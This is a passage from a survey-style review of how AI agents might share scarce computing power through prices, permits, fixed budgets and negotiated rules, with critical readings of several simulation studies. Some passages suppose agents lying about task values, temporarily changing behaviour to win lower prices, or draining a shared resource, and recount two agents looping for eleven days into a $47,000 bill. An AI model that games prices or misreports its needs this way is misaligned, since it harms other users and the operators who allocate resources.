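These indexes measure the average amount paid per token, which can fall even when providers don't change their prices. Suppose a company buys half its tokens from a model that costs $2 per million and half from one that costs 40 cents per million, for an average of $1.20. If it starts buying 80 percent of its tokens from the less expensive model, the average falls 40 percent, to 72 cents, although neither price has changed.

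This is part of what happened. Many businesses switched to cheaper models, and agents' longer tasks reused more stored text, which providers sell at a discount. Providers also cut their prices to win customers. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) mentions an 80 percent cut for one OpenAI model. None of these causes requires idle processors, and the number of tokens businesses used kept growing.

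The rental price of processors is a better sign of scarcity than the price of tokens, because processors are the resource that can run out. Rent can rise while tokens become cheaper if each processor produces more of them. If rent goes up 20 percent and a processor produces three times as many tokens per hour, the rent per token falls by 60 percent. But the rental price is not a dual price either. It also reflects borrowing and construction costs, and the price in a long-term agreement is weak evidence of whether a particular cluster is full at a given time.

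Roytburg reports that companies responded to the cost of AI by starting to make cheaper models the default for their employees, and that the most advanced models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent by September. People set those defaults after seeing the bills, so the figures are not evidence that the agents themselves responded to prices.

### Tradable permits for computation

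A regulator or operator can also fix the total quantity and let users trade shares of it. Trading sets a price, but the total stays the same whatever the price is. Governments use this system, called cap-and-trade, to limit pollution.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a version for large AI companies. It would cover the electricity used to run models for customers, but not to train them. Each year, a public body would give every company free allowances according to the formula

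allowances = computation × benchmark × assistance factor.

The benchmark is the power that an efficient company needs for each unit of computation. The assistance factor is normally 1, but the public body could lower it to penalize practices such as using fossil fuels. Companies could sell spare allowances or save them for later years, and would face heavy penalties for exceeding their total.

Suppose the benchmark is 1 allowance per unit of computation and two companies each perform 100 units, so each gets 100 allowances. The first needs only 0.8 allowances per unit, which leaves it 20 to sell. The second needs 1.25 per unit, so it must buy 25 more or do less computation.

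The evidence for the proposal is a mathematical model. A company in the model performs x units of computation at a cost of a per unit, and suffers a loss of 1/xᵏ from the limited quality of its results, where k sets how quickly more computation helps. Without permits, its best choice is

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If a permit for one more unit of computation sells for b, the cost per unit rises from a to a + b, because a company that uses a permit can no longer sell it. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

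This result treats each company's allowance as fixed, but the proposed formula gives more allowances to companies that compute more. If allowances depend on current use, each unit that a company at the benchmark computes earns it permission for another. The permit price then no longer affects how much the company computes, and it returns to 10 units. A company that needs only 0.8 times the benchmark amount per unit earns permission for 1.25 units with each unit it computes, and would choose about 11.5 units, more than without permits. Basing allowances on earlier years would delay this incentive but not remove it.

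The scheme would therefore reward using less electricity per unit of computation without capping the total. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to become stricter over time, but computation could still grow faster than efficiency improves. Allowances based only on a company's use in a fixed past period would cap the total. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances for all companies because those would force the largest ones to turn users away. They also discuss objections that regulation could slow innovation, weaken national security or drive companies abroad.

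An annual permit would not prevent a shortage lasting an hour. The operator of a single cluster could instead issue hourly permits that add up to the cluster's capacity and let agents trade them. Total use would stay within that capacity even if agents responded poorly to the price, as long as the operator refused work without a permit.

### A fixed budget for each agent

The simplest alternative to a moving price is to give every agent a budget and stop it when the budget runs out. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) begins with a company whose research system had no such limit. Two of the system's four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the company received a bill for $47,000.

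Under this scheme, a contract states what the agent must deliver and how many tokens, searches, dollars and minutes it may use. The software ends the contract when the agent reaches any of these limits. An agent can pass work to others, but the budgets it hands out cannot add up to more than its own, so it gains no extra resources by starting fifty copies of itself. Spawn had a similar rule for its simulations.

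Ye and Tan tested the scheme on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another checking it. With contracts, the agents used an average of 3,461 tokens instead of 34,606, a 90 percent reduction. They solved 52.9 percent of the problems instead of 60.0 percent, a difference of five problems. This difference was not statistically significant, but a test of this size could easily miss a real loss of quality.

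The token budget itself probably accounted for little of the saving, because at 50,000 tokens it was more than ten times what the agents with contracts typically used. Those agents were also limited to three rounds of revision instead of six, and received regular updates on their remaining budget. Either could explain much of the saving. The main benefit of the contracts was avoiding the occasional runaway task, since token use varied far less with them.

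In a second experiment, a chain of three agents researched 50 topics, and the budgets they received never exceeded the total. However, one agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software counts a request's tokens only after the model has finished answering, so it can block the next request but not interrupt the current one. Limiting the length of each answer reduces the possible overrun.

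Fixed budgets also require someone to judge in advance how much computing power a task should get. In a test with 50 logic puzzles, agents solved 70 percent under a contract that required quick answers and 86 percent under one that allowed more time and reasoning. A fixed budget is the same at busy and quiet times, whereas a price that fell when processors were idle would let an agent buy the extra reasoning then.

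For a shared cluster, the main weakness is that each contract limits one task and not the combined demand at any moment. A thousand agents with 50,000 tokens each can all start in the same minute. The operator could add a per-minute limit to every contract and keep the total within the cluster's capacity, but processors would then sit idle whenever some agents did not use their share.

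## Simulated populations of software agents that respond to a price

To fill a cluster without overloading it, an operator needs some idea of how the agents will respond to a price. Four recent studies simulate that response in populations ranging from six searching drones to 500,000 ordering programs. The researchers wrote the agents' decision rules in all four, so no agent could ignore the price, bargain over it or lie for its own benefit. The studies therefore test the easier part of the problem, whether a price works on agents that cooperate.

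### Forecasting the response

The largest population comes from Amazon's supply-chain system. Wang and colleagues simulate up to 500,000 ordering policies, which are programs that each buy one product. The policies share a weekly limit on warehouse intake, and a planner steers them by broadcasting a cost for each week's intake.

Trial and error works badly here because orders take weeks to arrive. By the time the planner notices that a price was too low, the excess stock is already on its way. Simulating how every policy would respond to each candidate price takes too long with hundreds of thousands of products, so Wang and colleagues train two neural networks on simulated data. The first, the forward map, takes a proposed series of prices and predicts total intake for each of the next 26 weeks. The second, the inverse map, takes a target intake for each week and returns prices that should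 meet those targets.

Both maps are simple in the two-agent example. Total use at price p is 9/p − 2, so the forward map turns a price of 1.5 into a total of 4, and the inverse map turns a target of 4 into a price of 1.5. An operator with an accurate inverse map could set the right price without searching for it. The planner at Amazon also uses the maps to compare plans. It uses the forward map to check whether a plan is feasible, and the price from the inverse map to judge whether extra capacity would be worth its cost.

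Both maps depend on the mix of agents. Suppose a population of products uses 1,000 units a week, and each product cuts its orders by 10 percent when intake costs $1. If half of them are replaced by products that order just as much without a price but cut their orders by 50 percent at $1, total use without a price is still 1,000, but at $1 it falls to 700 instead of 900.

To account for this, Wang and colleagues sort the products into ten groups by demand and give the maps a summary of each group, including its share of all products and of total demand. They also train the maps on deliberately skewed populations. In one test, a model without the summaries or the skewed training had an average error of 10 percent on the usual population and 30 percent on one with more high-demand products. A model with both had errors of 6 and 7 percent on the same populations. An operator of AI agents could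 face a similar change in its mix of agents when many customers switch to a new AI model.

Overall, the population summary lowered forecast error by 16 to 19 percent and capacity violations by 20 to 51 percent. The 20 and 51 percent figures match the two comparisons in this table, which covers the usual population. Near-limit weeks are weeks when intake would have exceeded 90 percent of capacity without a price.

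| How the planner finds the price | Average excess over capacity | Near-limit weeks more than 10% over |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse map, no population summary | 2.0% | 14.2% |
| Inverse map, with summary | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Trial prices, separate forecast for each product | 8.6% | 34.1% |
| Trial prices, forward map with summary | 4.2% | 18.7% |

None of these methods keeps intake within the limit every week. When high-demand products dominated the population, intake under even the best method exceeded capacity by more than 10 percent in about a quarter of near-limit weeks. A warehouse with no room for the excess would need a hard cap as well.

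The maps do not need data on every agent. With a random sample of about 20,000 policies, the forward map predicted the total for 500,000 almost as well as with the full population. Prices that the inverse map derived from such a sample also worked for the full population. This suggests that operators of AI agents could study only a sample of their users in detail.

Wang and colleagues also compared the forward map's predictions with real arrivals from a period when the intake target was 20 percent lower than usual. The average error was 11.1 percent, compared with 13.3 and 18.1 percent for the two directly comparable alternatives. A simulation of a different ordering policy, which is not directly comparable, had an error of 24 percent. A simple correction based on early real data reduced the forward map's error to 6.9 percent. The researchers did not test the inverse map, which sets the price,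 in real operations.

The policies could not ignore the price, because their designers built them to account for it and they stayed fixed throughout the study. They also had no reason to bargain for a lower price, since one company owns them all. Independent agents might, because the maps learn from each agent's past use. An agent that knew this could temporarily change its behaviour to get a lower price later, although it would have to be large or act with others to make much difference.

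### Changing what the agents want

Amazon's policies respond because the cost is part of their objective. Smith, Dong and Yang (2025), in *Engineering Social Optimality via Utility Shaping in Non-Cooperative Games under Incomplete Information*, propose changing the rest of the objective too. In one of their simulations, 60 bidding bots share 20 units of computing power. Each bot asks for between 0 and 1 unit, and the operator adjusts a public price with the price update rule. In the price-only version, a bot that asks for x units at price p tries to maximise

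θ ln(1 + x) − p x,

where θ sets how much the bot values computing power. In the reshaped version, the bot's own valuation gives way to a benefit that follows an S-shaped curve and an extra cost that grows with the size of the request. Smith and colleagues argue that the price-only objective can lose its curvature under heavy load, which would make the price oscillate.

Each version ran 100 times for 500 rounds, and violations were counted in the last quarter of each run. Price-only bots typically exceeded capacity in every one of those rounds, while bots with reshaped objectives typically did so in none. If this result held generally, a price alone could not enforce even a simple limit on obedient agents.

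An extra unit is worth θ/(1 + x) to a price-only bot, and this value falls at a rate of θ/(1 + x)² as x grows. Since x cannot exceed 1, the rate is always at least θ/4. The objective is therefore strongly concave over the whole permitted range, however heavy the load, and each bot has exactly one best request at any price. Under these conditions, the price update rule converges if the step is small enough.

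The study draws θ at random with a median of 1 and about two thirds of values between 0.55 and 1.8. Total demand then equals 20 units at a price of about 0.9, where four in ten bots ask for nothing. Near that price, demand falls by about 38 units for each unit increase in price. If the bots respond fully in every round, a safe step must therefore be below 2/38, or about 0.05.

The 100 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with oscillation. A price that swings around its correct level produces too little use in some rounds and too much in others. Random errors in the bots' responses, which the study includes, would tend to have the same effect. If use exceeds capacity in every round, the update rule must be raising the price each time, so the price is still approaching its final level from below.

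How much this matters depends on the size of the excess, which the study does not report. It also states no tolerance, so a millionth of a unit over the limit counts as much as ten units. Suppose the bots respond fully and without error, the price starts at zero and the step is 0.001. The price then climbs closer and closer to its final level, and total use exceeds 20 units in all 500 rounds. The violation rate is 100 percent, although the excess in the last quarter of the run is less than a hundredth of a unit. A much smaller step could have left a large excess when the run ended, and readers cannot tell from the published rate which of the two happened.

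The 0 percent figure may have a simple explanation as well. The S-shaped benefit depends on

exp(−(2.2/s)^1.6),

where s is a signal such as how long a job has waited. Smith and colleagues do not specify how a bot's request affects this signal. If s is simply the amount requested, the expression reaches only 0.03 at the largest permitted request, and it curves upward over the whole range instead of levelling off. For about nine bots in ten, the extra cost would then outweigh the benefit, and they would ask for nothing even at a price of zero. The remaining bots would use about 6 of the 20 units, so the limit would never come into play.

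The study also gives conflicting figures for the welfare gap, the amount by which total value falls short of what a central planner could achieve. The gaps are about 0.004 with reshaped objectives and 0.28 with price alone in the text, but 0.106 and 1.48 in the results table. Both pairs favour reshaping. However, the planner's objective includes the S-shaped curve, so the price-only bots are scored on an objective they were not optimising. A companion supply-chain simulation has a similar discrepancy, with price-only violation rates of 100 percent in the text and 50 percent in the table. The experiment would need to be repeated with the size of each violation recorded before it could count as evidence against a plain price.

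Smith and colleagues call the bots non-cooperative because each pursues its own objective. But the researchers choose that objective, and the bots cannot keep their original one or negotiate over the price. The owner of an AI agent would usually want it to keep its original objective. Reshaping objectives is more realistic for a company that runs all the agents itself, but such a company could also assign each agent a share of the resource.

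### Tasks that need several services

Each bot wanted a single resource, but an AI agent's task may need several at once. In *Real-Time AI Service Economy*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) consider tasks that run in stages, such as a camera feed, a nearby processor that picks out features, and a large model in a distant data centre. They argue that the pattern of dependencies between stages largely determines whether prices settle.

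The favourable pattern is a tree, in which any two bottlenecks are either separate or one inside the other. Suppose a data centre can handle 10 requests a second, at most 6 of them with a large model and 7 with a small one. If each task needs only one of the models, a higher price for the large model sends some users to the small one. The models are then gross substitutes, and Scarf noted that prices settle under this condition. Lovén and colleagues show that prices matching supply and demand exist in such cases, and that an auction with rising prices can find them efficiently.

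With tangled dependencies, there may be no such prices. Suppose a camera feed, a processor and a data link can each serve one task at a time, and three tasks each need two of them:

| Task | Needs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed and processor | $22 |
| 2 | Processor and link | $21 |
| 3 | Link and feed | $20 |

Any two tasks need a resource in common, so only one can run, and the best outcome is to run the first, which is worth the most. That leaves the link idle, so its price should be zero. With the link free, the processor must cost at least $21 to discourage the second task, and the feed must cost at least $20 to discourage the third. The first task would then cost at least $41, but it is worth only $22. No set of prices produces the best outcome, so a price update rule has no such prices to converge to.

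Lovén and colleagues propose that an intermediary, which they call an integrator, manage the tangled services and sell them as a bundle. In the example, the integrator would sell a single slot that includes whichever services the buyer needs. At any price between $21 and $22, only the first task would buy the slot.

They tested these ideas in 1,620 simulation runs. Most runs had 50 agents, whose tasks had deadlines and used processors in devices, nearby stations and the cloud. The next table shows the results under heavy load. Price volatility is the standard deviation of the price's proportional change between rounds, so 0.27 means changes of about 27 percent were typical.

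| Dependencies | Demand compared with capacity | Tasks dropped | Price volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 43% | 37% | 0 |
| Tree | 52% | 49% | 0 |
| Branches that split and rejoin | 83% | 90% | 0.11 |
| Tangled | 111% | 99.8% | 0.27 |

The order fits the theory, but the tangled tasks also demanded more than twice as much capacity as the tree-shaped ones. Prices for tangled tasks were just as steady under light load, when the tasks needed only 37 percent of capacity. Prices for tree-shaped tasks were very unstable, with a volatility of 1.69, when the researchers divided the capacity into smaller pools with restricted access. Spare capacity keeps prices near zero, so it probably explains much of the stability in the table.

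The integrators reduced price volatility by up to 70 to 75 percent. With 60 agents, heavy load and branching tasks, volatility fell from 0.34 to 0.10. The integrators also averaged each new price with earlier ones. A version with this smoothing but without the efficiency gains that the researchers attribute to bundling reduced volatility almost exactly as much, so bundling was not the main cause.

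Smoothing the price did not help agents complete more tasks. In that same test, about 99 percent of tasks failed with or without integrators, so an operator who judged the system by its steady price would have missed the failures. In several less crowded tests, the integrators increased price volatility from 0 to about 0.1. The theory therefore supports bundling more than these simulations do.

All of this assumes truthful bidding, meaning that each agent reports what its tasks are really worth. Lovén and colleagues compared the market with a rule that ignored prices and served the tasks with the highest expected value. The total value differed by less than 1 percent, so prices were almost unnecessary when agents were honest. Prices could be useful if agents lied, because under the simpler rule an agent could move ahead of the others by exaggerating the value of its tasks.

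In theory, an auction can remove the incentive to exaggerate by charging each winner for the value that others lose because it won. The first task in the example would pay $21, the value of the task it displaces, and a higher bid would not change that price. Lovén and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, honest bidding is then the best strategy within each round, but they did not simulate this auction or any dishonest agents.

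One of those conditions, that an agent's tasks be independent of one another, rules out a shared budget. If an agent has $30 for two tasks, a higher price for one leaves less money for the other, and the two purchases no longer behave like substitutes. The fixed budgets that keep individual agents from overspending can therefore undermine the proof that they will bid honestly. The theory also assumes that integrators report their capacity truthfully, but an integrator that is the only seller of a bundle could profit by offering less of it, as California's power companies did with the output of their plants.

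### A price with capped grants

The fourth study, *Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (Rezazadeh, Chergui and colleagues, 2026), uses a hard cap in addition to a price. It simulates six agents, such as drones, that look for eight survivors in a disaster area and coordinate over a radio link to a base station. In one set of tests, all the agents share the link, which can carry a limited amount of data each second.

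Each agent estimates how much a message would help the team and asks to send it only if this value exceeds the cost of delivering it at the current price. Its request states how much capacity it needs and how valuable the message is per unit of capacity. The base station grants the most valuable requests first, as long as they fit, and then broadcasts a new price:

new price = price × exp(D/B − 1),

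where D is the total capacity requested and B is the capacity available. If the price has fallen to zero, it restarts from a tiny positive value once requests exceed capacity, because multiplying zero would leave it at zero.

Suppose the link has 300 units of capacity and three agents each request 150. The base station grants the two most valuable requests and makes the third agent wait. Requests are 50 percent above capacity, so the price rises by a factor of exp(0.5), or about 65 percent. If the agents had requested 150 units in total, the price would have fallen by 39 percent.

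The base station never grants more than the link can carry, so agents cannot exceed its capacity under this scheme. The price still responds to full demand, since D includes refused requests as well as metered use. The scheme also requires little communication. The price takes up 8 bits per second and each request 16. Rezazadeh and colleagues tried having agents report all their options so that the base station could calculate the best schedule, but the extra reports used more capacity than they saved.

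They compared the scheme with the best of 38 periodic schedules, in which agents send updates at fixed intervals and the base station divides the capacity fairly. In a rescue task, agents had to reach survivors before a deadline, with a target of saving about 86 percent. With 300 units per second, both methods met the target. The agents that responded to prices used 2,100 units per mission, while those on the best periodic schedule used 10,000.

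The advantage was much smaller in a search task, where the agents only had to find everyone quickly. With 600 units per second, the periodic schedule used 1.16 times as much capacity. With 300, there was no significant difference, and with 150 neither method reached the target.

The study also leaves unclear how much of the saving came from the moving price. The agents already had a fixed minimum price below which they sent nothing. When each agent had its own 100 units per second and no shared price, the periodic schedule used 1.19 times as much capacity in the search task, about the same as with the shared link. The study did not test the shared link with a cap and a fixed minimum price but no moving price, a test that would have separated the effects.

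Agents can save capacity even when their estimates of a message's value are rough. Rezazadeh and colleagues added random errors to the estimates, again with separate capacity for each agent. With errors that were typically a factor of seven, the agents still used between 1.3 and 9.6 times less capacity than the periodic schedules. An error changes a decision only if the message's value is close to the cost of sending it, so agents still send clearly important messages and hold back trivial ones. The estimates did have to bear some relation to the messages' content, because the saving disappeared in the standard search task when the researchers shuffled the estimates at random.

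These were honest errors. The agents work for one team and follow a set rule, so none has a reason to exaggerate. In another test, small language models chose where half of the agents searched, but the agents still used the same rule to decide which messages to send.

Agents with competing owners would be tempted to exaggerate, because nobody pays the price in this scheme. Agents only compare it with the value of a message. An agent that claimed a very high value for every message would receive its grants first. If it also requested more capacity than it needed, the price would rise and honest agents would send less. The cap would still protect the link, but the honest agents would bear the whole shortage.

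## Language-model agents sharing a limited resource

Language-model agents don't follow a fixed decision rule written by researchers, as the simulated bots and drones did. Several recent experiments have observed how groups of them use one limited resource. The first three below charge the agents nothing. They test whether agents limit their use voluntarily or how they react to shared information, so they provide only indirect evidence about prices. Few experiments test prices directly by giving agents a toll, a tax or a rising price.

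### A reserve that refills itself

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, had four copies of one model run four households that share a store of electricity. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare electricity by day and needs 10 kWh at night. A household that saves all of it in its own battery is still 2.75 kWh short, so four such households need 11 kWh a night from the store. Each agent decides how much electricity to save, give to the store and request from it, and how much demand to switch off. When requests exceed what the store holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and the utility grid supplies the rest.

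The store also refills by itself, much as a fish stock does. If it contains S kWh and can hold K, each round adds

r × S × (1 − S/K).

Renewal is zero when the store is empty or full, and peaks at rK/4 when it is half full. The store's capacity, K, is 60 kWh, and it starts with 30 kWh. The scarcity ratio is the households' combined need divided by peak renewal. The researchers varied the ratio by changing only r. At r = 0.917, peak renewal is 13.75 kWh and the ratio is 0.8. At r = 0.611, peak renewal is 9.17 kWh and the ratio is 1.2.

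Even at 1.2, the agents could have kept the store about half full by switching off a total of 1.83 kWh a night, less than half a kWh per household. If they take the full 11 kWh instead, the store shrinks slowly at first and then faster, because once it is less than half full, it renews more slowly as it empties. If wear is ignored, the store loses 1.8 kWh in the first round and 6.6 kWh in the ninth, and is empty in the tenth.

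In the experiment, the agents' requests over the first 12 of 24 rounds averaged about 11 kWh, which is 1.21 times peak renewal and almost exactly the households' combined need. The average was 1.04 times peak renewal for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.11 for Grok 4.3 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The store became effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs, and households took more than 90 percent of the power they needed from the grid in the second half of the run. With the same instructions and a ratio of 0.8 or 1, the agents kept the store at or very near a healthy level, so they were not draining it out of habit.

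To find out whether the depletion was avoidable, the researchers calculated two benchmarks. In the first, a "social planner" chooses one policy for all four households to serve the group. In the second, open access, each household does what is best for itself given what the others do. If each round counts 95 percent as much as the one before, both benchmarks preserve the store, even at a ratio of 1.2. If each round counts 90 percent as much, the open-access households drain the store about as badly as the worst of the models did.

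A selfish household that looked far enough ahead would have held back for its own sake, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. The models acted as if impatient, although the experiment can't distinguish impatience from a poor understanding of how the store renews. The models had been told, however, that heavy use could reduce later capacity. Asking for more reasoning reduced Gemini's average shortfall below the half-full level from 46 to 10 percent, but did not help the other two models.

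A price could make up for some of this short-sightedness. If the operator charged for each kWh according to how much it would reduce later renewal, even an agent that ignored the future would take less, provided it cared about today's bill.

### Two roads and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested the effect of shared information in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Fifty agents running GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads for 60 rounds. A road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes when n of the N agents use it. Every trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road.

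Each agent's instructions included the rules of the game, the roads it had taken on the previous five days, and its travel times on those days. The researchers varied the broadcast that every agent received. The last three columns of the table concern the agents' tendency to choose whichever road was less crowded in the previous round.

| Broadcast | Mean travel time (minutes) | Average share choosing the less crowded road | Minutes lost to bias | Minutes lost to variation |
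|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96% | 34 | 0.1 |
| Travel times on both roads | 71 | 69% | 6 | 5 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 54% | 0.4 | 4 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 | 4% | about 34 | little |

The travel times are medians of ten runs and the losses are averages, so the rows do not add up exactly.

Without a broadcast, nearly every agent changed roads every morning, and the crowd moved back and forth together. With the warning, about 96 percent of the agents stayed on the same road. If 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 × 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, saving about 69 minutes. Agents rarely did this, even in runs extended to 100 rounds.

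The split between bias and variation comes from the formula for travel time. Let f be the share of agents that choose the road that was less crowded last time. Over many rounds,

mean time = 60 + 160 × [(average f − ½)² + variance of f].

Bias is the extra travel time caused by an average f that is too high or too low. If f is always 0.96, the average trip takes about 34 minutes (160 × 0.46²) longer than it should. Variation is the extra travel time caused by swings around the average. If f alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, its average is ideal, but the swings still add 6.4 minutes to the average trip. The agents without a broadcast had a large bias and almost no variation, because they overreacted by the same amount every day.

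Opposite biases can cancel out. About 69 percent of agents that received travel times chose the less crowded road, compared with 4 percent of those that received the warning. If each group kept to its habits, warning about 30 percent of the agents and sending travel times to the rest would lead about half of them, on average, to choose that road. In tests with groups of 20, the mean time was lowest, at 65 minutes, when five agents (25 percent) received the warning. It was 71 minutes when none did and 95 when all did. Mixing the groups left more variation than the 30 percent calculation predicts, so the gain depends on more than the average share choosing each road.

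### People and other models on the same roads

People did much better, averaging about 62 minutes across twelve groups of 20, whether they received the travel times or the tip with the warning. They would have achieved the same average by flipping coins. Some people usually followed the broadcast and others usually did the opposite, and these habits were fairly stable, whereas the agents barely differed from one another.

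In mixed groups, people learned to use the road the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44. An owner who sent an agent into such a group would have been worse off than one who drove.

The size of the problem depends on the model. The warning also made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash avoid the less crowded road more often, but neither settled on one road permanently. Their mean times rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes. Both had chosen against the tip fairly often even without the warning, and the warning made their choices steadier, which offset much of the added bias. Turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini reduced the mean time under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, crowded onto one road at the default reasoning setting even when they received only the tip.

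Language-model agents can reduce crowding by adjusting their choices over time. In *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (2025), 40 agents chose between two roads with different speeds. All of them took the faster road on the first day. After six days, both roads took 65 minutes and the agents stopped switching.

### What a broadcast price might do

A price also reaches every agent at once, so it could set off a synchronised response, as cheap overnight electricity did among electric cars. Ezaki and colleagues' results suggest a less obvious risk. An agent that learns a processor has become cheap might stay away because it expects a rush, and if all the others reason the same way, the processor stays idle. Sending the new price to some agents earlier than others could help for the same reason that warning a minority did.

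The experiment can't show how agents would respond to an actual charge, because the broadcasts gave the agents information but didn't charge them for trips. An even split was already in every agent's interest, whereas Pigou's drivers need a toll because each gains by taking the narrow road. The instructions also told all agents to consider how others might react, which probably encouraged them to second-guess the crowd.

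Travel time was the closest thing to a price in the game, since it rose with use and the agents had to bear it. When the researchers added the previous day's travel times to the warning, the share of agents choosing the less crowded road rose only from 4 to 13 percent. Agents that give up a saving of more than an hour because of a one-sentence warning might also misread a price.

### Seven small models and a coin

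In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a resource that only C of them could use at once, with C ranging from 1 to 6. In each round, each agent either tried to get access or held back. If no more than C agents tried, those that tried gained a point and the others lost one. If more than C tried, the resource was overloaded, and those that tried lost a point while the others gained one.

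The agents run on six small models (one appears twice) with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Each model receives the number of attempts in recent rounds as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. It doesn't read the rules or reason about them. Software adds up the probability that the model gives to numbers no higher than the capacity, C. An agent with a disposition of 1 tries to use the resource with that probability, and an agent with a disposition of 0 tries with one minus that probability. If the total is 70 percent, the first agent tries 70 percent of the time and the second 30 percent.

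Johnson compared five versions of this population. In the simplest, agents have no working model and each tries with probability C/7. The more elaborate versions add different models, dispositions that change with wins and losses, and finally groups, or "tribes", of agents with similar dispositions. The simplest version overloaded the resource least often when capacity was less than about half the population, and the most elaborate versions did so least often when capacity was higher. The crossover stayed near one half with 11 and 15 agents.

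Much of this may be a matter of averages. In the version with tribes, about three or four agents tried in each round, even when there was room for more. Agents that simply try half the time would do much the same. Elementary probability gives the chance of overload for seven such agents, next to that for agents that adjust their odds to the capacity:

| Capacity | Each tries with probability C/7 | Each tries with probability 1/2 |
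|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

The two columns cross between 3 and 4, around half of seven, even without any intelligence or tribes. The low figures at the bottom right also have a drawback, because with room for five, agents that try half the time leave an average of one and a half places empty.

The comparison also favours the simplest agents in one respect, because their odds of C/7 depend on the capacity and the number of agents, neither of which the other agents know. The result is therefore better evidence for giving agents good odds than for making them less intelligent. An operator that knows both numbers could broadcast the odds, much as a utility could tell electric cars to start charging at random times.

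The experiment is weak evidence about current models. Three of the seven agents run on GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Johnson added the learning rule and the tribes in code around the models, so the experiment is no evidence that models form tribes by themselves. Johnson does cite a test by Mori and colleagues in which GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than the small models in the same game. Newer models could work out the right odds if they knew the rules. However, the agents on Ezaki and colleagues' two roads did know the rules, and flipping a coin each morning would have given them a mean time of 61 minutes.

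### Agents that make their own rules

Agents could agree on limits instead of relying on restraint. Much of this research builds on GovSim, a simulation from 2024. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes its design, in which five copies of one model share a fishing lake, a pasture or an environment that their factories pollute. Each agent decides every month how much to take. Most groups failed to preserve the resource.

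Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the five fishers pass laws. After each catch, an agent may propose a law as a short computer program. Software tests the law and previews its effects, and the agents vote. A law that wins a majority applies in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose fines, move money between agents or expel a member.

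The five agents each need 7 units of fish per round, or 35 in total. In the easiest version, the lake can supply 50 units a round indefinitely, and 52.5 percent of groups without laws and 75 percent of groups with laws lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. The difference is nine runs out of 40, which is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. In the hardest version, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units a round. No group survived intact without laws, and only one in 40 did with them.

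Since 28 units feed only four agents, the group must either lose a member or draw on savings. The agents often proposed expelling a member, but passed only 1.6 percent of such laws when the preview named who would go. Rehm then put one fixed law to many votes. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed and 55 percent when the removal would happen in a later round. Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 percent, mostly because agents shared out the treasury instead of expelling anyone. The shortage is at most 7 units a round, or 84 over the whole game, so careful groups could have covered all of it from the treasury.

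Catch limits were the most common proposal, and 35 percent of them passed. Agents that share a cluster might therefore agree on reasonable caps while there is room for everyone, but an operator should not count on them to decide which agents stop when there isn't. With a price, the operator can settle this without anyone having to name those agents.

Restraint is also harder to sustain in larger groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write strategies for games of this kind, some meant to serve the group and others their owner. In one game, the software doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group. A contributor in a group of 4 gets back half of its own contribution, compared with only about 3 percent in a group of 64. The researchers then let 512 simulated users copy whichever assistants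 earned more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings fell.

### Taxes and tolls

A tax can change which strategy earns the most. *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2025) adds a tax to a simulation of nine farming households along the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. Farmers upstream take water first, which can leave too little for farmers downstream and for the fish in the lake at the river's end.

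Each farmer pays a tax of 0.25 × (own fields + neighbour's fields) × own fields. If both neighbours have four fields, each pays 8. If one of them adds a fifth, that farmer's tax rises to 11.25, so each extra field costs more when the river is already heavily used. Without the tax, only the three households furthest upstream prospered, and the others were in debt within ten years. With the tax, all nine households did well for a century and kept both farming and fishing.

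However, the study did not test the tax on language models. A model helped draft the description of the game, and the researchers rewrote it as an equation that included the tax. Gambit, a program that solves games, then calculated what each farmer would do. In other versions of the simulation, language models did choose how many fields to irrigate, but instead of taxing them, the researchers told them to be altruistic, balanced or self-interested. Those instructions worked much less well than the tax. The study therefore compares a solver's calculations under a tax with language models' choices under instructions, and it doesn't show how the models would have responded to the tax.

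Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, come closer because their model takes a toll into account. One language model represents all the drivers who choose between a free road and a faster road that costs 30 Hong Kong dollars. Each day it uses the travel times and the toll to choose which roads to use more. A fixed rule then shifts some traffic to those roads, in steps that shrink over time.

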